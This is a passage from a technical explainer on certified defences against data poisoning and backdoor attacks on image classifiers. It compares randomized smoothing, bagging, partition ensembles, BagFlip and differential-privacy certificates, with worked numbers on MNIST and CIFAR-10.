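The next table shows the vote share the certificate requires with two labels when the attacker changes one pixel from black to white in each poisoned image.

| σ | Vote share needed, 1 poisoned image | Vote share needed, 600 poisoned images |
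|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.977 | out of reach |
| 2 | 0.69 | out of reach |
| 10 | 0.54 | 0.993 |
| 20 | 0.52 | 0.89 |
| 50 | 0.51 | 0.69 |

More noise always lowers the required share, but it also brings the actual share closer to an even split. Certification succeeds only where the actual share exceeds the required share.

This explains why, in Weber and colleagues' measurements, more noise lowered RAB's certified accuracy at small radii and raised it at large ones. A modest majority is enough to certify a small radius, so extra noise mainly reduces the number of correct predictions. Large radii exceed the maximum that a small σ can certify, so only the noisier ensembles can certify anything there.

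Weber and colleagues tried to keep the models in agreement by using differentially private training, which makes each model less sensitive to individual training examples, but this did not significantly improve certified accuracy.

Changing the shape of the noise doesn't seem to help either. *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* (Kumar, Levine and colleagues, 2020) tested noise distributions of several shapes on CIFAR-10 test images and found that, for a given σ, the shape had almost no effect on how often the classifier returned the right label. The experiment did not involve noisy training sets, but it gives no reason to expect that another distribution would allow much more noise at the same accuracy.

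### Is this the "curse of dimensionality"?

Zhang and colleagues explain the small radii differently. In their paper on BagFlip, they call the certificates of Wang and colleagues and of Weber and colleagues "practically ineffective due to the curse of dimensionality". The curse of dimensionality refers to problems that get worse as the number of input entries, d, grows. An MNIST image has 784 entries, and the full MNIST training set has about 47 million.

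Three groups proved theorems of this kind for randomized smoothing in early 2020. All three studied noise on a test input, and their results depend on how we measure the attack. The L2 norm belongs to a family in which the norm of order s is

(|δ₁|^s + |δ₂|^s + …)^(1/s).

Norms of higher order give more weight to the largest changes. In the limiting case, the L∞ norm is the size of the largest change to any one entry, so an L∞ bound of 0.1 lets the attacker change every pixel by up to 0.1.

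Kumar and colleagues considered noise that is independent and has the same continuous, symmetric distribution in every entry. They proved that, if the winning label has at least half the vote, the largest radius that the vote shares p₁ and p₂ of the top two labels can certify is at most

σ / (2√2 · d^(1/2 − 1/s)) · (1/√(1 − p₁) + 1/√p₂).

For Lp norms with p above 2, the certified radius shrinks as the dimension d grows. For L∞, it shrinks in proportion to 1/√d. For L2, it does not depend on d.

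The proof uses a classifier that depends only on the sum of all d entries. Independent noise partly cancels in the sum, so it moves the sum by only about σ√d. An attacker who raises every entry by ε moves the sum by εd, and can therefore match the noise with an ε of about σ/√d. With a million entries, that is a thousandth of σ. The same change has an L2 norm of ε√d, which is about σ regardless of d.

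Gaussian noise certifies a radius within a constant factor of the best that any distribution in a broad family can achieve, so its certificate can be used to show how the radius differs between norms. The table uses σ = 0.5 and 1,000 unanimous votes.

| Norm | Certified radius, one MNIST image as input | Certified radius, all 60,000 training images as input |
|---|---|---|
| L2 | 1.23 | 1.23 |
| L4 | 0.23 | 0.015 |
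| L∞ | 0.044 | 0.00018 |

*Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images* (Blum, Dick and colleagues, 2020) gives a lower bound on the noise a certificate needs. The bound applies to any noise distribution, even if the noise in different entries is related, but it assumes that the guarantee must hold for every possible base classifier. For norms of order s above 2, the variance of the noise in at least 99% of the d entries must grow at least in proportion to d^(1 − 2/s). For L∞, this means that σ must grow with √d. For L2, a constant amount of noise per entry is enough.

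The constants in this theorem are loose. Suppose an attacker may change every pixel by 0.1 and the top two labels have 75% and 25% of the vote. For one MNIST image, the theorem requires an average noise level of only 0.14 per pixel, while the Gaussian certificate needs 4.2. But for an input the size of the whole training set, even the theorem requires 34.

*Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* (Yang, Duan and colleagues, 2020) proved the broadest of the three results. It covers every smoothing distribution, even one that changes from input to input, as long as the certificate uses only the probabilities of the labels under noise. For norms of order s above 2, no such method can achieve useful certified accuracy beyond a radius that scales as d^(1/s − 1/2). For L2, the limit is a constant that doesn't depend on d. The paper describes the theorem of Blum and colleagues as indirect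 evidence, because large noise doesn't by itself prove that a classifier must fail.

### Does the L2 radius ever shrink with dimension?

For some kinds of noise, the certified radius shrinks as the number of entries in the training data grows. Kumar and colleagues proved that if the noise in each entry is uniform with standard deviation σ, the L2 radius is less than 2√3 · σ/√d, where d is the number of entries, whatever the vote share. With a σ of 0.5 on all 60,000 MNIST training images, the limit is 0.00025, about one five-thousandth of what Gaussian noise can certify. RAB's experiments used Gaussian noise, however, so this result doesn't explain its small radii.

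Another bound appears to contradict the claim that Gaussian noise escapes the problem. *Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2024) cites a 2021 result by Wu and colleagues that limits the L2 radius to 5/√d times another quantity for any continuous noise symmetric around zero, and concludes that the radius shrinks as d grows.

The other quantity is the radius of a ball around the origin that contains a given share of the noise vectors, roughly the winner's vote share. For Gaussian noise, this ball also grows with d, because a noise vector with d entries has a length of about σ√d, so the two factors of √d cancel. With a σ of 0.5 and a vote share of 0.993, the limit is about 2.7 for one MNIST image and 2.5 for the whole training set. The certified radius would shrink with d only if the user kept the length of the noise vector fixed by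 adding less noise to each pixel as the number of pixels grows.

Higher resolution doesn't necessarily weaken an L2 certificate either. If we double the height and width of the images, the 1 and the 7 differ in 400 pixels instead of 100, so the L2 distance between them is 20 instead of 10. They are then as easy to tell apart as before under twice as much noise. The L2 norm of a trigger that covers the same part of the picture also doubles, so the two effects cancel.

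### What the theorems imply for poisoned training data

The three groups proved their theorems for test inputs, but the theorems also apply to a training set treated as one long input, because the mathematics doesn't depend on what the entries represent. They severely limit what smoothing can certify against an attacker who may change every pixel of every training image slightly. The L∞ radius of 0.00018 in the table is less than a twentieth of one brightness step.

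A backdoor attacker usually changes a small share of the images, and RAB measures the total change in the L2 norm. The certified radius is 1.23 whether the training set has 60 images or 60,000, provided that the models agree equally well. The certificate covers so little because the norm of the attack grows with the square root of the number of poisoned images. If a trigger fully changes one pixel in each of 600 images, the attack has a norm of 24.5, however many clean images the training set contains.

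The phrase "curse of dimensionality" fits RAB in one respect. Limiting the trigger size in each of r poisoned images restricts the change to each image separately, much as the L∞ norm restricts the change to each pixel separately. The certified trigger size falls as 1/√r, just as the certified L∞ radius falls as 1/√d in d dimensions. The relevant dimension here is the number of poisoned images, not the number of pixels in the training set.

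The phrase fits the certificate of Wang and colleagues less well. They count changed entries, and the theorems about norms above L2 don't usefully apply to such counts. For black-and-white pixels, the vote share their certificate requires depends only on the number of changed entries, not on the size of the images or the training set. That number grows with every image the attacker poisons. The number of pixels made the certificates much harder to compute, but faster computation would not have made them larger.

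Zhang and colleagues were right that the certificates are too small for practical use, but their explanation doesn't follow from the dimension theorems. This affects which remedies are worth trying. Reducing the number of pixels would not change how the required noise grows with the number of poisoned images. Training each model on a small random sample, as BagFlip does, reduces the number of poisoned images used to train any one model.

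## How much of the limit comes from sampling and from ignoring how the learner works?

Besides adding more noise, the user can try to get a larger radius by training more models or by using knowledge of the learner in the proof. Training more models brings the proven vote share closer to the true one, but this helps very little. The proof so far has used only the votes, and adding knowledge of the learner can help a great deal if the learner is simple enough to analyse.

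### Even a unanimous vote has a ceiling

When all N models agree, the proven vote share is α^(1/N). With α = 0.001, the user therefore can't rule out a share of about 6.9/N of votes for other labels, however good the models are.

When pixels flip with probability 0.1, each changed entry can make the losing votes nine times as frequent, so certifying one more change takes about nine times as many models. Wang and colleagues describe a correction for testing many images, which doubles the number of models needed for 1,000 images.

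| Changed entries | Unanimous models needed, one test image | Unanimous models needed, 1,000 test images |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 121 | 242 |
| 2 | 1,116 | 2,232 |
| 3 | about 10,070 | about 20,140 |
| 4 | about 90,600 | about 181,300 |
| 5 | about 816,000 | about 1.63 million |

With the correction, the number of models needed grows with the logarithm of the number of test images. Certifying a million images together takes only three times as many models as certifying one.

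With about 70 more networks, Wang and colleagues could have certified three changes instead of two, but only for digits on which every network predicted the same label. If one network predicted a different label, they would have needed about 13,460 networks instead of 10,070.

The ceiling explains little about why the vote labelled roughly 620 digits correctly without reaching a radius of 2. Certifying two changes required about 9,962 of the 10,000 votes. With unlimited networks, a true share of 99.38% would have been enough, equivalent to 9,938 votes. Only digits with vote counts between these two numbers could have gained from more sampling. On the others, the networks disagreed too often, and training more of them would only have given a more precise estimate of that disagreement.

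### A million models under Gaussian noise

The Gaussian radius, σ · Φ⁻¹(p), also grows slowly with the number of models. The last column of the table shows how many training images the attacker could alter at σ = 0.5 by turning one pixel in each from black to white.

| Models, all in agreement | Largest radius | Altered images the certificate can cover |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.50σ | 0 |
| 1,000 | 2.46σ | 1 |
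| 10,000 | 3.20σ | 2 |
| 100,000 | 3.81σ | 3 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.35σ | 4 |

Training a thousand times as many models increases the certified radius by 77%, enough to cover three more poisoned images. Covering 600 poisoned images at this noise level would take a radius of 49σ. For that, the share of models that vote against the winning class would have to be below about 10⁻⁵²³, which is too small to establish by sampling.

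The ceiling matters less when the attack changes the images only slightly. The MNIST certificates of Weber and colleagues needed a true vote share of only 0.69 to cover a pattern of norm 0.1 in six images. Proving that share with 1,000 models takes about 735 votes for the winning label, so sampling prevented certification only for images whose true share was roughly between 0.69 and 0.73.

### What each vote costs

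When randomized smoothing protects only a test image, each vote takes one prediction by a trained model, so Cohen and colleagues could use 100,000 votes per image. Protecting the training set requires a complete training run for each vote. If one run takes a minute, 10,000 runs take a week on one machine, 90,600 take nine weeks and 816,000 take more than eighteen months.

The training runs can proceed in parallel, and once they finish, each new test image requires only one prediction per model. This is still a heavy burden for a system that answers many requests, because it has to store all 10,000 models and run each of them for every answer.

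Rose and Oprea wrote a program that trains models in parallel to save time, but their 2026 experiments still used 10,000 models on MNIST and 1,000 on CIFAR-10, the same numbers the two groups used in 2020.

Calculating the vote share exactly, instead of estimating it from samples, removes the ceiling that sampling puts on the certified radius. Rosenfeld and colleagues did this for a linear classifier, and Weber and colleagues did it for nearest neighbours, but nobody has a formula for the vote share of ordinary neural networks.

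### The worst learner that fits the votes

Even when the vote shares are known exactly, the certificate must hold for every base function with those shares. Weber and colleagues prove that their bound is tight when the user knows only that the winning label's share is at least p_A and the runner-up's is at most p_B. For any tampering that fails their test, some base function with shares of exactly p_A and p_B has a smoothed prediction that the tampering can overturn.

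They prove this by constructing the function.

1. For each noisy copy, calculate how many times more likely it is under the tampered data than under the received data.
2. Return the runner-up for the copies with the highest ratios, until these make up a share p_B of the copies of the received data.
3. Return the winning label for the copies with the lowest ratios, until these make up a share p_A.
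4. Divide any copies in between among the other labels.

On the received data, this function produces exactly the votes the user observed. Tampering makes the copies with high ratios more common, so the runner-up ties with or overtakes the winner. For tasks with more than two labels, a condition in the theorem ensures that the copies in between can be divided without any other label exceeding p_B.

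The function can calculate the ratios only if it has the received training set and the attacker's exact change built in, so nobody would train such a classifier.

The theorem shows that no calculation using only the vote shares and the noise can certify a larger radius. Rose and Oprea say that their method uses nothing specific to the dataset or the learner, and that using such information might give stronger certificates.

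### How much could the learner's structure add?

A bound that is tight over the set of all learners can be very loose for a particular one. In the extreme case, tampering cannot affect a learner that answers 1 regardless of its training data, yet after 10,000 unanimous votes the flip-noise certificate gives it a radius of only 2.

A slightly less artificial learner shows where the loss comes from. Suppose it averages one corner pixel over 6,000 training images and predicts 7 if the average exceeds 0.02 and 1 otherwise. The pixel is black in all the images. Under Gaussian noise with a σ of 0.5, the average has a standard deviation of only 0.0065, so the label 1 gets 99.9% of the vote. The certified radius is 0.5 × 3.1, about 1.55.

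This radius is exact in the L2 norm, because brightening the pixel by 0.02 in all 6,000 images is a change of norm 1.55 and produces a tie. But a backdoor attacker who turns the pixel white in individual images must alter 120 of them to raise the average to 0.02. The certificate therefore covers only two altered images, although the prediction withstands 119.

Someone who knew that this learner gives every image the same small weight could prove the larger number with one division, without adding noise or training extra models, but we can't infer the equal weighting from the votes. A neural network is far harder to analyse and may depend heavily on a few images, so we can't tell from this example how much a typical certificate underestimates robustness.

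### What the gap between certified and measured accuracy can show

In Weber and colleagues' one-pixel attack on MNIST, 41.2% of the selected images got the right label and 23.5% also had a certificate. The share of these images that would keep the right label under every permitted change to the training images is therefore at least 23.5%, apart from the small chance that a certificate is wrong, and at most 41.2%, because the rest were mislabeled under the attack.

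The 17.7-point gap between the two percentages may exist because the user trained too few models, because the worst-case learner is much more fragile than the real one, or because there is a stronger attack that nobody tried. The percentages don't show how much each of these contributes. Better attacks would lower the upper figure and better proofs would raise the lower one, but nobody can know in advance where they would meet.

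A small gap is more informative. The gap was less than ten points for Rosenfeld and colleagues' linear classifier on MNIST 1/7, so even a perfect proof for that classifier would add less than ten points.

Measured accuracy is an upper bound on certified accuracy only when both are for the same models, and a different defence produces different models. Weber and colleagues also describe the measured accuracy of other defences as an upper bound on RAB's certified accuracy, but their own results contradict this. Spectral Signature, a defence that detects and removes suspicious training images, reached 3.4% against the one-pixel attack on MNIST, below the 23.5% that RAB certified.

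### Following the attacker's influence through training

One way to use the learner's structure is to work out every model that the attacker could have produced. *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* (Sosnin, Müller and colleagues, 2024) does this for networks trained by gradient descent. Ordinary gradient descent takes a batch of training examples, calculates how the error would change with each weight (the gradient), and moves the weights a small step in the direction that reduces the error. The new method updates a lower and an upper limit for each weight at every step.

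1. Set both limits to the weight's starting value.
2. For each example in the batch, bound the gradient over all weights within the current limits. Do this once for the example as received and once for every change the attacker may make to it.
3. For each weight, add up these bounds, assuming that the attacker has altered the n examples with the greatest effect.
4. Move the upper limit by the step that leaves it highest and the lower limit by the step that leaves it lowest.
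5. Repeat the last three steps for every batch.

The final limits enclose every model the attacker could have produced. If every model within them gives a test image the same label, the user has a certificate. It requires no voting or noise, holds with certainty, and applies to one ordinary network instead of an ensemble. The attacker may change images and labels within a set range. To cover examples with arbitrary content, the user must also clip the gradients, which caps each example's influence.

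Sosnin and colleagues applied the method to datasets on energy consumption, medical imaging and autonomous driving. The method can cover backdoors as well as triggerless attacks, because its last step can account for all permitted changes to the test image together with all possible weights.

The method's weakness is that its limits include many models that no attacker could produce. If the attacker can alter only one example, and altering the first would move weight A most while altering the second would move weight B most, the method still allows both movements at once. It also allows n altered examples in every batch, even if the attacker can alter only n in the whole training set. Calculating the exact range of the gradients is too hard for sizeable networks, so the method uses bounds that are easier to compute, which Sosnin and colleagues acknowledge can be much too wide.

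The excess accumulates because the distance between the two limits grows at each step by the step size times the uncertainty in the gradient, and can never shrink. Training can bring two slightly different networks back towards the same solution, but the limits don't move closer together when this happens. After enough steps, they may enclose networks that between them give every possible label, in which case the certificate guarantees nothing. Randomized smoothing doesn't have this problem, because its proof compares the training sets before training begins and holds however long training takes.

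### Replacing the network with a kernel

The neural tangent kernel removes the need to track the intermediate steps of training. A kernel measures the similarity between two inputs, and this one is derived from a network's design. In the limit of infinite width, a network's predictions depend on the training set only through these similarities and the labels, so finding the worst attack becomes an optimisation problem about the finished classifier.

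Sabanayagam and colleagues based their exact label-flipping certificates on this kernel, as did Mohgaonkar and colleagues, who reached 1,000 flips on CIFAR-10. According to Rose and Oprea, this line of work has also produced certificates against poisoning and backdoors for support vector machines and for graph neural networks, which classify the nodes of a network.

The large numbers for CIFAR-10 don't apply to altered images, because changing one image changes its similarity to all the others. The certificate is also only approximate for networks of finite width.

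### Can private training enlarge the radius?

Differentially private training limits each example's influence directly. At every step, it picks a random batch, clips each example's gradient to a maximum length, sums the clipped gradients, and adds Gaussian noise. An example can then change the sum by at most the clipping length, whatever image or label the attacker gives it.

When Weber and colleagues used private training for RAB's models, certified accuracy did not improve significantly. Some of their results were high, such as 97.4% certified at a total radius of 1 for a one-pixel pattern on MNIST, but that backdoor succeeded on only 0.4% of the images. They give no figures for ordinary training at the same settings, so the size of any difference is unknown.

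The result is less surprising because RAB's proof uses only the vote shares and the noise on the training images. Clipping and noise during training could therefore help only by changing the votes, and the certificate did not use the privacy guarantee.

Other researchers have built certificates on that guarantee. Rose and Oprea trace them from Ma and colleagues' 2019 bound on average accuracy to Liu and colleagues' 2023 method for single predictions. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* criticises the 2023 method for neglecting how an attack's effect grows with the number of poisoned examples. If R of them land in the same batch, they can move the sum of the gradients R times as far as one can. The 2026 paper corrects this and replaces the earlier privacy calculation with a tighter one.

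A private training method guarantees, for every set B of possible outcomes, that

P(B | received data) ≤ e^ε · P(B | tampered data) + δ.

Here ε and δ are two numbers that describe the strength of the guarantee. If B contains all the models that label the test image 1, and these have a vote share p on the received data, rearranging gives

P(B | tampered data) ≥ e^(−ε) · (p − δ).

Each training method satisfies the guarantee for many pairs of ε and δ. Its privacy profile lists the smallest possible δ for every ε, and the user can choose the pair that gives the highest bound. For one black-and-white pixel with a flip probability of 0.1 and a vote share of 0.95, the best choice is e^ε = 1/9 and δ = 8/9. The bound is then 9 × (0.95 − 0.889) = 0.55, the same as the Neyman–Pearson lemma gave. Earlier methods lost part of the guarantee because they summarized the training method's privacy less completely.

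In the CIFAR-10 experiments, each step used a batch of about 128 out of 50,000 images and noise three times the clipping length, and training ran for eight passes through the data. One image's total effect on training was about 0.048 standard deviations of the noise, by an approximation the paper found to be close. If 1,000 models all made the same prediction, the certificate could cover an attacker adding or removing at most about 51 whole images.

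Rewriting an image counts as removing one and adding another, so this equals about 25 rewritten images, or 0.05% of the training set. That share is small, but the attacker may put anything into those images. At RAB's setting on MNIST, the same number of models could certify against only one pixel being turned from black to white in a single image.

The method can also cover a trigger in the test image if the user adds Gaussian noise to that image. A trigger with a norm equal to the standard deviation of that noise would lower the limit from 51 images to about 47, because the squares of the two effects add. The paper reports certified accuracy for such joint attacks on MNIST and CIFAR-10.

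Private training also has drawbacks. The noise reduces accuracy, and the experiments started from a network already trained on ImageNet, so the certificate does not cover an attacker who could tamper with ImageNet. Longer training weakens the guarantee, and four times as many passes would halve the number of images covered. The calculation must also treat every combination of additions and removals separately, giving 52 cases for a radius of 51.

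The user still has to train many models to estimate the vote share, and even a million unanimous models would raise the certified radius only from 51 images to about 91. The certificate must also still hold for the worst function of the trained weights, so it is tight only for a user who knows nothing about how those weights turn an image into a label.

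## Does training on small random samples enlarge the certified region?

If an attacker poisons 600 of 60,000 training images, a random sample of 100 images contains one poisoned image on average, and 37% of such samples contain none. A user who trains each voting model on its own small sample therefore faces a much smaller attack in each vote. This is the idea behind bagging, an old method for making classifiers more stable. Jia and colleagues proved a certificate against data poisoning for bagging.

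### Models that never see a poisoned image

The user draws k training images at random with replacement and trains a model on them. The user repeats this N times and combines the models' predictions by vote. The pixels and labels are unchanged, so the only randomness comes from the choice of images.

Suppose the attacker rewrites r of the n training images. The share of samples that contain at least one of them is

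m = 1 − (1 − r/n)^k.

The proof assumes that an attacker fully controls any model whose training sample contains even one poisoned image. In the worst case, all of these models voted for the winning label before the tampering and vote for the runner-up afterwards. If they make up a share m of all the models, the winner loses m of the vote and the runner-up gains m, so the prediction is safe if the winner originally led by more than 2m. With two labels, the winner's original vote share must exceed ½ + m.

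The calculation doesn't depend on what the poisoned images contain, because the radius is a number of whole images and the attacker may replace each one and its label with anything.

Estimating the vote share from a finite number of models also shrinks bagging's certified radius only slightly. With 60,000 images and samples of 100, the largest possible radius is 414 images, because beyond that more than half of the samples contain a poisoned image. A unanimous vote of 1,000 models certifies 406. The loss is small because tampering adds to the losing share at most the fraction of samples that contain a poisoned image. Under flip noise, each changed entry can instead multiply the losing share by nine, so even a tiny share can become a majority after a few changes.

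On the full MNIST, Jia and colleagues report a certified accuracy of 91.1% against 100 poisoned training images, using 1,000 models, each trained on a random sample of 100 images. Poisoned images appear in 15% of the samples, so the right label needs a lead of 31 percentage points. The 100 poisoned images contain 78,400 pixels, whereas Wang and colleagues could certify changes to two pixels.

The certificate also covers inserted and deleted images, which the noise schemes can't handle. When 1,000 models vote unanimously, the radius is 406 for rewritten images, 413 for inserted ones and about 2,500 for deleted ones. The radius for deletions is larger because deleting images can take votes away from the winner but can't create votes for another label.

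The largest possible radius is about 0.69 · n/k, so smaller samples give larger radii. On MNIST, this maximum is 1,370 images with samples of 30 and 41 images with samples of 1,000. But a model trained on 30 digits has seen only about three examples of each, so it will make more mistakes. Jia and colleagues found that transfer learning, which starts from a network trained on other data, significantly improved certified accuracy. The attacker must not be able to tamper with that other data, as with RAB's fine-tuning.

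### Fixed partitions

Levine and Feizi's partition ensembles protect against altered images as well as flipped labels. A hash function assigns each training image to one of N parts, and the user trains one model on each part. Inserting or deleting an image can change only one model. Rewriting an image can change two, because its new hash may move it to another part.

The certificate follows from counting votes. If the winner leads by 200 votes, an attacker has to change about 100 models to overturn the result. The user draws no random samples, so the guarantee holds with certainty as long as training gives the same model every time. Levine and Feizi certified at least half of the MNIST test images against more than 500 inserted images. On CIFAR-10, where a model needs far more data to be useful, they certified at least half against only nine.

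Chen, Li and colleagues (2022), in *On Collective Robustness of Bagging Against Data Poisoning*, point out that random sampling puts some images in many more samples than others, a weakness that partitions avoid. With 1,000 samples of 100 images each from MNIST, an average image appears in 1.7 samples. By a rough count, about 100 images appear in seven or more samples each, and about half of the samples contain at least one of these images. An attacker who knew which images were in each sample could choose to poison those 100.

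The radius of 406 is guaranteed only if the attacker chooses the images without knowing the draws, so a user who publishes the samples, or reuses them after the attacker has seen them, loses that guarantee. Chen and colleagues prove that no certificate based only on the samples and votes can withstand an attacker who reaches more than half of the models.

The proposed remedy, hash bagging, uses several hash functions to form the samples, so that every image reaches about the same small number of models. For 1,000 samples of 100 images from MNIST, two hash functions are enough, and an inserted image reaches at most two models. The attacker must therefore insert at least 251 images to reach more than half of the models.

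Chen and colleagues also improve the way certified predictions are counted. Certified accuracy is normally calculated as if the attacker could choose a different poisoned training set for each test image. A real attacker has to choose one set for all of them, and the poisoned images that would change one prediction may not affect another. The researchers therefore estimate the largest number of predictions that a single poisoned set could change. This is a hard optimisation problem, so they split the test set into small groups, solve the problem for each group and add up the results, which gives an upper bound on that number.

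### A trigger reaches every model

Every model receives the test image with the trigger in it, including the models trained on clean samples. Bagging and partition ensembles add no noise to the test image, so their proofs don't bound how many of these clean models might change their votes when the trigger appears.

For a test image that contains the trigger, the guarantee, like RAB's, is only that training on the honest data would have given the image the same label. It also covers changed training labels, which RAB's does not. A small trigger would probably rarely mislead models that had never learned it, but proving this requires adding noise to the test image.

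*Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* combines a partition ensemble with Gaussian noise on the test image. Rose and Oprea derive the same bound in a different way. Suppose the attacker alters 10% of the parts and adds a trigger whose L2 norm equals the σ of the test noise. The altered parts can shift the vote share by 0.10. The trigger can shift the vote share among the other 90% by up to 0.38, which adds 0.34 to the total shift. With two labels, a vote share above 0.945 therefore guarantees that the attack cannot change the prediction. The user trains the models once, on data without noise, and can reuse them for every test image.

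### Sampling and flipping together

BagFlip, by Zhang and colleagues, adds flip noise to bagging. For each model, the user draws k training images and flips their pixels and labels at random. To cover backdoors, the user also flips pixels of the test image.

The proof again sorts the noisy copies by their likelihood ratio, which now depends only on the changed entries in the sample. The calculation therefore needs the number of poisoned images in the sample and the number of their changed entries that show the attacker's values.

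We can apply this, with a flip probability of 0.1, to the one-pixel backdoor on MNIST 1/7 with 130 relabelled training images, a total of 261 changes. Without sampling, no achievable vote share could certify a prediction against this attack. With samples of 100, the required share is 0.99956, which requires about 15,600 unanimous models. With samples of 30, the required share falls to 0.966. Most of that is due to the trigger in the test image, since certifying against a change to that one pixel alone requires a share of 0.944.

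Zhang and colleagues report that BagFlip matches or beats earlier methods, including plain bagging, against triggerless attacks, and outperforms earlier methods against backdoors. Its advantage over plain bagging depends on how the attacker changes the data. If the attacker slightly alters every pixel of a 784-pixel image, all 784 pixels count as changed, and flipping pixels offers no useful protection. Rose and Oprea note that BagFlip can then certify no more than bagging.

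The number of steps in the calculation is proportional to d³ + k²d², where d is the number of entries in an image and k is the sample size. For MNIST and samples of 100, that expression is about 6.6 billion. Rose and Oprea found a formula for which the number of steps depends on how many pixels the attacker may change per image instead of on d. For one pixel, the corresponding figure is 10,000.

BagFlip also treats a label as one more pixel, so labels and pixels must have the same number of possible values and the same flip probability. With black-and-white pixels and ten classes, the method therefore can't certify against changed labels.

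### Separate limits for each kind of tampering

Rose and Oprea generalise these schemes. They describe the attacker by four limits:

- the number of training images the attacker may alter
- how far the attacker may change each of those images
- whether the attacker may also change their labels
- how far the attacker may change the test image.

RAB limits only the total change across all training images, and bagging limits only the number of images changed. With separate limits on the number of images and the change to each, a user can ask for a guarantee against 600 images that each change by an L2 norm of at most 1. The attacker may replace existing images but not insert or delete any.

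The defence follows the same pattern as BagFlip, but the user may choose any suitable noise for the pixels and different noise for the labels. This makes the exact likelihood ratios hard to compute, because a noisy sample doesn't identify the images it came from, and 100 draws from 60,000 images have 60,000¹⁰⁰ possible outcomes.

Rose and Oprea avoid the problem by using f-divergences, which measure how much two distributions differ by averaging a convex function f of their likelihood ratio. Examples include the Kullback–Leibler divergence and the total variation distance. The total variation distance, T, is the largest amount by which the tampering could change any label's vote share, so a two-label prediction is certified when p − T > ½.

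A family called hockey-stick divergences gives sharper results. For a chosen factor β of at least 1, the divergence H is the smallest number for which

losing share after tampering ≤ β · losing share before + H

always holds. A β of 1 gives the total variation distance. A larger β lets the losing share grow by a greater factor but makes H smaller, and the user can pick whichever β gives the best guarantee. If the exact divergences are available for every β, the certificate is as strong as the one from the Neyman–Pearson lemma.

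Because the number of possible samples is huge, Rose and Oprea calculate the divergence for each possible number of poisoned images in a sample, then average the results. This gives the bound for a learner whose input includes which images were drawn. A real learner receives only the noisy images, so the bound may be looser than necessary. The method adds no slack for plain bagging, and with flip noise the result is identical to BagFlip's certificate, which has the same slack.

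### 600 poisoned images

Suppose the attacker alters 600 of the 60,000 MNIST training images, changing each by at most 1 in L2 norm, and leaves the labels and the test image unchanged. For example, the attacker could turn one pixel from black to white in each of the 600 images. The user trains on random samples of 100 images.

Plain bagging can't certify anything here because 63% of the samples contain a poisoned image. RAB would need far too much noise to mask a total change of norm 24.5.

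Suppose the user also adds Gaussian noise with σ = 0.5 to the sampled images. If a sample contains s poisoned images, their combined change has a norm of at most √s, and the total variation distance is 2Φ(√s/(2σ)) − 1.

| Poisoned images in the sample | Share of samples | Largest possible shift in their vote | Contribution to the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.366 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.370 | 0.683 | 0.252 |
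| 2 | 0.185 | 0.843 | 0.156 |
| 3 | 0.061 | 0.917 | 0.056 |
| 4 or more | 0.018 | about 0.96 | 0.018 |

The contributions add up to 0.482, so a vote share above 0.982 certifies the prediction. The hockey-stick divergence with β = 2 lowers this threshold to about 0.962, because it gives an H of 0.425 and so allows a losing share of up to (0.5 − 0.425)/2 = 0.038.

The noise helps because it partly hides a single poisoned image. Plain bagging counts a sample with one poisoned image as entirely lost, but with the noise, that sample's vote can shift by at most 0.683.

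That benefit disappears quickly as the changes grow. If the attacker may change each image by a norm of 2, enough to add a fully white two-by-two patch (a common trigger), one poisoned image can shift the vote by 0.95 despite the noise. The required vote share rises to about 0.99993, which would take roughly 100,000 unanimous models to confirm. In Rose and Oprea's MNIST experiments with this sample size and noise level, certified radii were substantially larger than plain bagging's for a limit of 1, but for a limit of 2 they were nearly the same as if the attacker could change the images without limit.

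### Would models trained on 100 noisy digits agree that often?

A sample of 100 contains about ten examples of each digit. Averaging ten images with noise of σ = 0.5 still leaves an error of 0.16 in every pixel, and a network has to learn the differences between ten classes from these noisy images. Most models will probably recognise a clearly written digit, but it seems unlikely that more than 96% would give the same label to an untidy one.

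The vote must also clear that threshold by a margin. Rose and Oprea trained 10,000 models on MNIST and corrected for ten labels and 10,000 test images. With that correction, about 9,720 of the models must agree to certify a digit in the example.

Jia and colleagues' 91.1% doesn't settle the question, because those certificates required a lead of only 31 points and the models were trained on images without noise. In newer, more informative experiments, Rose and Oprea still found differences between types of noise on MNIST when 1.5% of the training images were poisoned, so some digits apparently kept a certificate at a higher poisoning rate than in the example. The agreement is therefore achievable for part of the test set.

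The user could also train on smaller samples. The next table shows the vote share needed with two labels for the same 600 poisoned images.

| Images per sample | Samples with a poisoned image | Vote share needed, plain bagging | Vote share needed with noise, each image changed by at most 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 26% | 0.760 | 0.684 |
| 50 | 39% | 0.895 | 0.785 |
| 100 | 63% | impossible | 0.962 |

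With samples of 30, plain bagging needs a vote share of 0.760, and the guarantee covers images that the attacker has rewritten completely. With samples of 100, the noisy models have more examples to learn from, but they need a much higher vote share, and their guarantee covers only small changes. We can't determine from the proof which choice certifies more digits, because that depends on the models' accuracy. Rose and Oprea write that they don't understand the trade-off between sampling and noise very well. For large changes they recommend plain bagging, because the noise needed to hide such changes would make the images impossible to classify.

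Training on small samples also takes less computation. In these experiments, each MNIST model trained on a sample of 100 images for 200 passes, or 20,000 image presentations. Each RAB model trained on all 60,000 images for 20 passes, or 1.2 million presentations.

### A one-pixel backdoor in 2% of the training set

The clearest gain over RAB came in the MNIST 1/7 backdoor experiment mentioned earlier, with changes of norm up to 1 and no relabelling. RAB certified nothing useful when more than 0.5% of images were poisoned, while Rose and Oprea's method still had a certified accuracy of over 45% at 2%.

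Two per cent of this training set is 260 images, so the certificate covers an attacker who turns one pixel white in 260 images of sevens and then in the test image. Among the experiments discussed so far, this is the first certificate for pixel changes in both training and test images that covers an attack of a realistic size. It doesn't cover an attacker who also relabels the images.

Each model trained on a sample of 100 images, with Gaussian noise (σ of 0.75 or 1) added to both the training images and the test image. Even with the stronger noise, certifying a digit at 2% requires a vote share of about 0.954. For nearly half of the test digits, more than 95% of the models must therefore have agreed on the right label, although each had learned from only about fifty noisy images of a one and fifty of a seven. Telling ones from sevens is easy, and this level of agreement would be much harder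 to reach with ten digits.

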